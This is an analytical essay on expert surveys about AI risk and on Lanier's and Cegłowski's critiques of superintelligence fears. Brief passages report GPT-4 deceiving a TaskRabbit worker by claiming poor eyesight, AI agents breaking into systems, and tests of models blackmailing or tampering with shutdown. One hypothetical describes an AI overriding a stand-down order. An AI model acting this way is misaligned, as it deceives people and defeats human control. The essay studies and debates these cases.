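Even a survey with a perfect sample would have had limited value. Luke Muehlhauser, who reported the most-cited authors' answers for the World Economic Forum in 2014, warned readers not to give them too much weight, because AI scientists are experts at building systems rather than at long-term forecasting. Etzioni wrote that surveys have "limited scientific value" and used one because Bostrom had. That was a reasonable way to test Bostrom's evidence, but a poor basis for a headline about what experts think.

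### Donald Trump and an apology

In his article, published seven weeks before the American presidential election, Etzioni also printed some of the fellows' comments. One anonymous fellow called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the "Donald Trump" of AI.

Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack "under the pretext of disputing his survey results". The complaint about the Trump comment was fair. But they also speculated about Etzioni's motives, writing that he designs a survey to produce the answer he wants and then "springs his trap". More charitably, Etzioni may honestly have regarded 25 years as the limit of useful foresight and assumed that other people did too, since in 2014 he had thought full AI within 25 years less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity.

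In their reply, Dafoe and Russell also exaggerated what Etzioni had written. They cited Chernobyl as a reason not to claim that a powerful technology "entails no risks", and then told the story of Rutherford and Szilard. Etzioni had made no such claim, and had called the risk of superintelligence a valid concern.

Etzioni's response appeared beneath theirs on the same day. He wrote that he should not have quoted the comparison with Trump and had not meant to endorse it. He said he had apologised to Bostrom by email and that Bostrom had "graciously accepted". He and his critics agreed, he wrote, that people should avoid personal attacks and use data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, a worry that the recent White House report had partly relieved. He did not explain why he had drawn a conclusion about a threat from a question about dates. He wrote that "time will tell" on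 their remaining differences.

### Three rounds of a larger survey

Dafoe was also helping with a much larger survey that year, led by Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. They wrote to 1,634 researchers from leading AI conferences, and 352 replied. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

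The researchers also read Russell's argument that an advanced machine may do exactly what people ask rather than what they want. Two-thirds thought this problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. Many of them therefore agreed with Russell that the problem mattered, but were closer to Andrew Ng on what to work on now. Nearly half wanted more safety research, while 11 per cent thought the field already gave safety too high a priority.

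Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when they added four more publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
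| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 58 per cent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5 per cent or more. There was also some support for Etzioni's view of the public debate, as 55 per cent of those asked why people worried about future AI blamed misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent".

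Critics thought the questions encouraged alarm. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had signed the Puerto Rico letter, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outdo people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that some of AI Impacts' money came from funders who worry about existential risk.

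Grace replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation had described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95 per cent of those who answered their first question finished the survey, so few could have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents had a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 per cent.

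This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the survey. But it also means many respondents gave a number for something they had hardly considered. Five per cent is a natural choice for someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and he was probably right. The figure is useful evidence against the claim that researchers see no danger, but it is much less useful as an estimate of the danger.

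### Field's two camps and the UCL survey

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that somebody could always turn off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Etzioni and Bostrom had disagreed in much the same way in 2014.

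Field found that 63 per cent of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that the least worried knew least about such ideas. He concluded that explanations of AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That may help, but the correlation does not show that learning the concepts would change anybody's mind, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. His sample was also small, and about a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme to which he belonged.

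Of those 111 people, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. These shares add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, since AI could cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent. But a reporter could have written a headline about worried experts or calm ones, depending on which figure they used.

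A team at University College London (UCL) avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024, which came from about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people they had invited. The 7.6 per cent response rate they give counts everyone who started the survey.

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. The team presented this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

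The survey shows that extinction is rarely an AI researcher's greatest worry, but not how many researchers worry about it at all, because it asked each person for only one concern. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still name misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". The AI Impacts results fit this reading. When Grace's team let people rate several dangers separately in 2023, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger.

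### How the wording changes the answer

Grace's team had tested the effect of wording from the start by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. In 2016, people asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better than humans gave a median of 40 years. Others were asked first about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then about when machines could do all jobs. Their median was 90 years. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the date for jobs should not be later than the date for tasks. Thinking about a surgeon's actual work may make automation seem harder, but Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why the gap was so large.

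Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. Researchers asked for the year by which the event would have an even chance of happening chose one 40 years away. Others were asked for the chance that it would happen within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. An answer of 50 per cent would have matched the first group's forecast. In 2023, asking for a probability instead of a date doubled the estimated wait for an even chance from 17 years to 34.

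Wording can matter even more for small risks. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

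Survey answers can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, reported in 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will call it rapid.

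Etzioni's question had several problems. It was about a date, it offered no option between "more than 25 years" and "never", and he reported the answers as opinions about a threat. He would have learned far more by also asking about the chance of a very bad outcome than by surveying another hundred fellows.

### "Not worried" and "far off"

The evidence contradicts the claim that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat. Etzioni's survey could not support it, and in 2023 more than a third of the researchers who replied to Grace's team gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. A milder claim, that most researchers are not very worried, is still disputed. The UCL results support it and the AI Impacts results count against it, partly because the two teams measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent without being very worried,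 though Nate Soares found such a chance alarming.

Etzioni was right that most experts in 2016 expected superintelligence to be far off, and a larger survey that year supported him. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the 44 fellows who signed their answers to Etzioni's survey. Judging by what he has since said about his old estimates, he probably chose "more than 25 years", though seven years later he was warning the public about the risks of AI.

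Whether experts still expect a long wait depends on the question. The 2023 respondents gave a date of 2047 for machines that do every task better than people, which was 24 years away and just inside the period Etzioni had called foreseeable. Their date for machines that could do every occupation was 93 years away. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagree widely, and their typical member expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the panel gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent.

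In 2023 the researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that, according to a report of April 2024, AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics, and that DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months later. The medal did not test the survey's forecast, because Olympiad problems already have solutions, but it showed how quickly a judgement about AI can go out of date. The forecast that superintelligence was "more than 25 years" away can't be settled until superintelligence arrives or we reach 2041.

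## Lanier, Cegłowski and the comparison with religion

Jaron Lanier and Maciej Cegłowski, critics who both made their living in technology, thought people believed in superintelligence because it had become a religion for those who considered themselves too rational to have one. Lanier added that this belief benefited whoever owned the computers.

### Lanier's myth

"The Myth of AI", published by Edge in November 2014, records an hour-long talk in which Lanier discussed the warnings from Musk and Hawking. Lanier respected both men and liked the technology. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition, and he admitted that the digital economy had been good to him. But he objected to the story that AI programs were leading to a new form of life superior to its makers. He said this story "adds a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field.

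Part of the resemblance to religion is that people expect a being far above them to run the world after some threshold, and they hope to influence it or live in awe of it. Lanier was more interested in who benefits. Priests once told people to build pyramids for a god, and the work enriched the priests. He thought technology companies did much the same when they gave a program a name and a personality, because this hid the people whose data made it work.

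Lanier's main example was translation. Researchers spent three decades looking for a compact set of rules that could turn one language into another. In the 1990s a team at IBM and others got usable results by matching new documents, phrase by phrase, with a huge stock of human translations. Because slang and the news change daily, companies had to keep collecting fresh examples from millions of translators, who did not know they were helping and were not paid. The programs still depended on these translators while driving down their earnings, unlike cars, which had made buggy whips useless. Lanier did not accept free online services as payment. He argued that a musician who lives from one gig to the next has nothing when he falls ill, and that people invented wages, savings and property for that reason.

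Lanier also argued that the danger lay in the "actuator", the part of a system that acts on the physical world. If anybody could print a cheap drone that kills people, a swarm of them would be just as deadly whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program released it. He thought talk of dangerous algorithms let people avoid the harder political question of how to stop anyone from doing harm with such devices.

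### Paying for training data

Lanier's complaint about data became more important once companies trained language models on millions of books and much of the internet. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books the company had taken from pirate sites. The judge set aside about $101.5 million of it for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement involved more than 300,000 writers and came to about $3,100 a title, which implies some 480,000 titles. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), the journalist Charles Graeber, one of the three main plaintiffs, was proud of the result but hesitated to call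 it an all-out win.

The money was for piracy rather than training. In 2025 the same court had ruled that training a model on books was fair use and needed no permission. Under that ruling, a company that had bought one copy of each book would have owed the authors nothing more. Lanier had wanted people to be paid for as long as a system kept using their work, whereas this was a single payment for illegal downloading.

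Other courts have not settled the question. Meta won a similar case in 2025, and the following June the authors asked the judge to let them appeal, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). An appeals court ruled against a defunct start-up in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database, but said the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. In New York, OpenAI has asked a judge to decide its copyright cases without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026), which speaks for rights holders, answered that a robust market in licences for training data already exists. If so, companies can hardly argue that paying is impossible. But that market suits a publisher with a large archive much better than a translator whose work is scattered across the web.

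Lanier's claim that AI depends on people whom its makers do not pay has proved correct. He was wrong about one detail, because language models now translate well after learning mostly from text that isn't translation. Whether companies owe money to the people whose work they use is still disputed. The data argument also has little bearing on how dangerous AI is, since a program can do as much harm whether or not its makers paid for its training data. Some programs don't need human examples at all, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing only against itself.

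### Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski, who ran a small bookmarking website, spoke to web developers in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. The text of his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". It opens in 1945, when physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, so the physicists had to work out whether the reaction would sustain itself. They found a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands intelligence that well, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either safety or disaster.

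He then presented Bostrom's case more fairly than most critics had, as six premises: thinking minds exist; brains are ordinary matter; many other kinds of mind are possible, including far cleverer ones; computers can still get much faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to improve itself. To illustrate where these premises led, he imagined a robot that tells jokes and helps to redesign itself. Its makers go home for the weekend, and by Monday it is so funny that anyone who talks to it dies laughing. He said he was trying to vaccinate his audience, not convince it.

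Matthew Gray replied for MIRI in January 2017. His *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* counts 22 arguments, 11 about AI and 11 about the people who fear it.

| Cegłowski | Gray |
|---|---|
| Nobody can define intelligence, so nobody knows whether it can be maximised | Some abilities help with almost every mental task, whatever people call them |
| Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier | An AI could hire somebody to do it |
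| A complex mind would have complex motives, and a paperclip machine might just write poems about paperclips | A company can pursue profit, a simple goal, in very complicated ways |
| The cleverest person he ever met lay around playing video games | Businesses have little reason to build a machine that does that |
| People cannot build a secure webcam, let alone a machine with perfect morals | Designers should give advanced machines limited tasks that do not require perfection |
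| Children need years of contact with the world to become intelligent | A machine can learn from millions of people's records at once |
| The power of intelligence comes from whole civilisations, not single minds | Copies of a machine can work together and share whatever each one learns |

The webcam argument doesn't belong in Cegłowski's list, because it is a reason to fear advanced AI. If people cannot write secure software, they will probably make mistakes in a superintelligence too. The lazy genius objection is stronger than Gray's short answer suggests, and Gray partly conceded it. People don't maximise anything, so it may be possible to build a machine that doesn't either, but Gray thought somebody would have to work out how.

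On childhood, Gray compared the experience a doctor and a program could gain. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 100,000 in 20 years. By his estimate, Britain's National Health Service deals with that many every 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of its records would have about 50,000 years of a doctor's experience. That figure is too generous, because a record leaves out most of what a doctor sees and hears, but even a hundredth of it would be 500 years.

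### Cats, drones and an internet connection

The examples of Hawking's cat and Lanier's drone both depend on the assumption that a mind without a body can do little harm. Gray answered that "an internet connection is enough" to trade shares, rent computers, and phone and hire people. An AI that needed a cat put in a carrier could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Six years later, in a test before its release, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots, though a researcher had helped it use the site.

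More serious cases followed. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without any robot or drone. That October, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, told a Harvard audience that AI systems had also found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure that month, and that the finders had disclosed the flaws so that others could repair them.

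If Lanier replied that every connected computer is an actuator, his advice to control actuators would mean controlling most of the economy. He also overlooked how an attacker responds to defences. Police can arrest teenagers, and drones released at random will not search for gaps in a fence, but a capable program might search for gaps in thousands of places at once.

Lanier's claim that the AI component would be "of little importance" has therefore been answered. He was right in 2014 that no algorithm could run such a campaign. His advice is still good where the dangerous equipment is scarce and easy to recognise. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether a person or a program designed them.

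### Can AI improve AI?

Cegłowski doubted that a machine could repeatedly improve itself. He argued that he could not find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat this until he was the greatest surgeon in history, because the parts of a brain depend on one another. He suspected that the same would be true of artificial minds. The AI that worked in 2016 came from training fairly simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and he saw no way to improve a trained network except by retraining it on more data.

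Gray pointed out that software has options a surgeon lacks. A program that finds a quicker way to do its own arithmetic can install the change and restart, or write a successor. But a faster program isn't necessarily a smarter one, and, as Chalmers had warned in 2010, each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

By 2026, Anthropic was measuring how much its AI contributed to AI development. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Coding is only one part of research. In a broader estimate published that month, Anthropic said Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. That figure is less precise than it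 looks because Anthropic used ratings from its own models to reach it.

A share of 26 per cent is a long way from an explosion. Suppose research consists of tasks done one after another, and Claude does its 26 per cent instantly. The other 74 per cent takes as long as before, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). With a share of 50 per cent it would go twice as fast, and with 90 per cent ten times. Most of the gain comes as the share approaches 100 per cent, which is why the rise since February matters more than the level. But the share could stop rising if the last tasks, such as choosing an idea worth testing, are the hardest to hand over. The agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested did badly at open-ended research. Experiments also need chips and time, however clever the software.

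Cegłowski was right that data would drive progress for years. But models now help write the software that produces their successors, which answers his objection that AI could get better only through more data. People still disagree about whether this could speed up beyond human control. Dario Amodei said in November that it could if AI built new models too autonomously (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Apollo Research, which tests AI models, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated.

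### Strangers in robes

Cegłowski's other arguments were about what the belief does to people. He said believers multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives and conclude that no other problem is worth their time. They come to see themselves as heroes, and some seek power the way they imagine a superintelligence would, with Sam Altman as his example. In his account, they expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being, they feel they must act at once, and "of course, they need money!" He counted four ways superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal, including a backup copy of the universe.

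All of this could be true and superintelligence could still be dangerous. Judging a belief by where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and judging it by who else holds it is guilt by association. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the ring because it explains how benzene behaves. Gray pointed out that a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says it is 5, but arithmetic shows that only the second is wrong.

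Cegłowski meant this argument for people who could not trust themselves to judge the claim, and he knew it was not a refutation. He asked his audience to imagine that strangers in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems unanswerable. He called weighing their arguments the inside view, and noticing the robes, the beads and the remote compound the outside view. He borrowed the problem from Scott Alexander, who as a young man had believed each crank history he read, then each rebuttal, and had concluded that he was too easily persuaded. For a listener like that, outward signs such as the robes count as evidence against the strangers' claim.

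How much a theory's cultish supporters should count against it depends on how often true warnings also have such supporters. Suppose somebody has heard 100 alarming theories, cannot find the flaw in any, and knows only that 5 are true. If cultish groups promote 57 of the 95 false theories and 1 of the 5 true ones, a theory they promote has a 1 in 58 chance of being true, which is under 2 per cent instead of 5. If they promote 38 of the false theories and 2 of the true ones, the chance is 2 in 40, still 5 per cent, so their support is not evidence either way.

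Many of Cegłowski's signs don't help distinguish a false alarm from a real one. People who warn of a real flood also say that it is urgent, that lives are at stake and that they need money. Expecting four kinds of immortality is a better reason for suspicion, though Gray replied that a person can worry about AI without expecting any of them. He agreed that looking like a crank is fair evidence against someone until you have heard their arguments, but said that the people worried about AI looked credible, naming Russell, Hinton and eight other researchers. He was less convincing when he complained that people taking the outside view would have dismissed Norman Borlaug, whose wheat fed much of Asia, if Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives. A listener who knew nothing about wheat would have been right to doubt him, because almost everyone who makes such predictions is wrong.

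Cegłowski had one especially good reason for not relying on the arguments. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because experiments could not test it with the technology of the time. That was nearly true in 2016, and Gray agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". It is much less true now, because researchers have tested whether models will blackmail people, tamper with a shutdown program or hide their intentions, and anyone can dispute what the results mean. The comparison was therefore out of date when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated it in June.

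### Who gains from the warnings

Bradley Love, a cognitive scientist at University College London, thought the industry had a motive for frightening people. He put an early version of his case, *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence* (Love, 2016), on his own website in May. The Conversation ran a later version after a speech by Hawking in October. In it, Love wrote that technology's leaders had "cast themselves as modern gods" who could extinguish humanity or make it immortal. He argued that this fed their egos, and that researchers who spoke of an existential threat got generous funding and a chance to mix with the rich.

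Love's own example of a real danger undermines his argument. He imagined an AI in charge of America's nuclear weapons that mistakes a reactor meltdown for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes the shake in his voice as a sign of coercion and launches. Love called this incompetence, not malice. But Bostrom and Russell had never said that an AI must be malicious to be dangerous, and they were worried about machines that override orders to stop.

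Ten months earlier, ITIF had made nearly the opposite complaint, warning that alarm would dry up the industry's funding. Instead, the industry received a great deal of money, which fits Love's charge better but doesn't prove that the alarm attracted it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, takes the charge further, calling the prophecy "a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn of extinction make themselves look indispensable, and that investors may stop asking about profits if a company is building humanity's last invention. He concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control.

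The charge fits executives better than people who give up their jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, Solnit (2026) quotes him insisting that this was "not a marketing stunt" and claiming that senior people express more fear in private than in public. Some readers called it a stunt anyway. If no behaviour would count against the charge, it explains very little. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) also found the belief sincere, though she dislikes much of what she hears in San Francisco.

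Someone can profit from a belief they sincerely hold, and the belief can also be true, as a locksmith's warnings about burglars often are. People still dispute how much the companies gain from the warnings, and by late 2026 some of their leaders thought that talk of superhuman machines was reducing public support for the companies.

### A god in a box

On 25 November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of Anthropic's staff thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They began with driverless cars, reasoning that once a machine is clearly safer than people, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Mills also described an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that presented a vision of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being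 Against Handoverism*, dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

The phrase fits Cegłowski's comparison with religion, and others like it appeared that month. Teslo described an employee of a large AI company who expected, without enthusiasm, that an "AI God" would rule. She also quoted Scott Alexander, who had called the version of handover he seemed to prefer "God". In that version, people become convinced that an AI is fully aligned and then let it choose humanity's direction. In August, Shullenberger's *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (2026) had compared the rivalry between AI companies to the feuds of splinter sects.

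Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought it "a terrible idea" to let AI govern but had mixed views on letting it finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover "a terrible idea". Each side still saw a commercial motive in the other. Some critics of Anthropic feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash, and Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with him. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover. In February, Amodei had said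 of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over".

The distinction between governing and finishing a task is sensible, but it may not hold for long. If people hand over one task at a time, each for a good reason, they could lose control of the whole without having voted on it. Dean Ball of OpenAI says that many in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it good. He disagrees, and points out that even today's AI has put far fewer people out of work than those people would have predicted.

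Lanier's point about priests is more useful than the resemblance to a religion. An AI that ran society would act on whatever values its makers had trained into it, so giving it power would also give them power. This objection is political, and it would be just as strong without the religious comparison.

The comparison with religion is still disputed as a description of some people in the industry, though it has more support than it had in 2016. It is no longer a good reason to dismiss the danger, because people can now examine the machines as well as the believers. Many of the people most afraid of superintelligence do not want it to rule anybody. Mowshowitz rejects handing control over to it, and concludes that every alternative is at least as bad except not building it.
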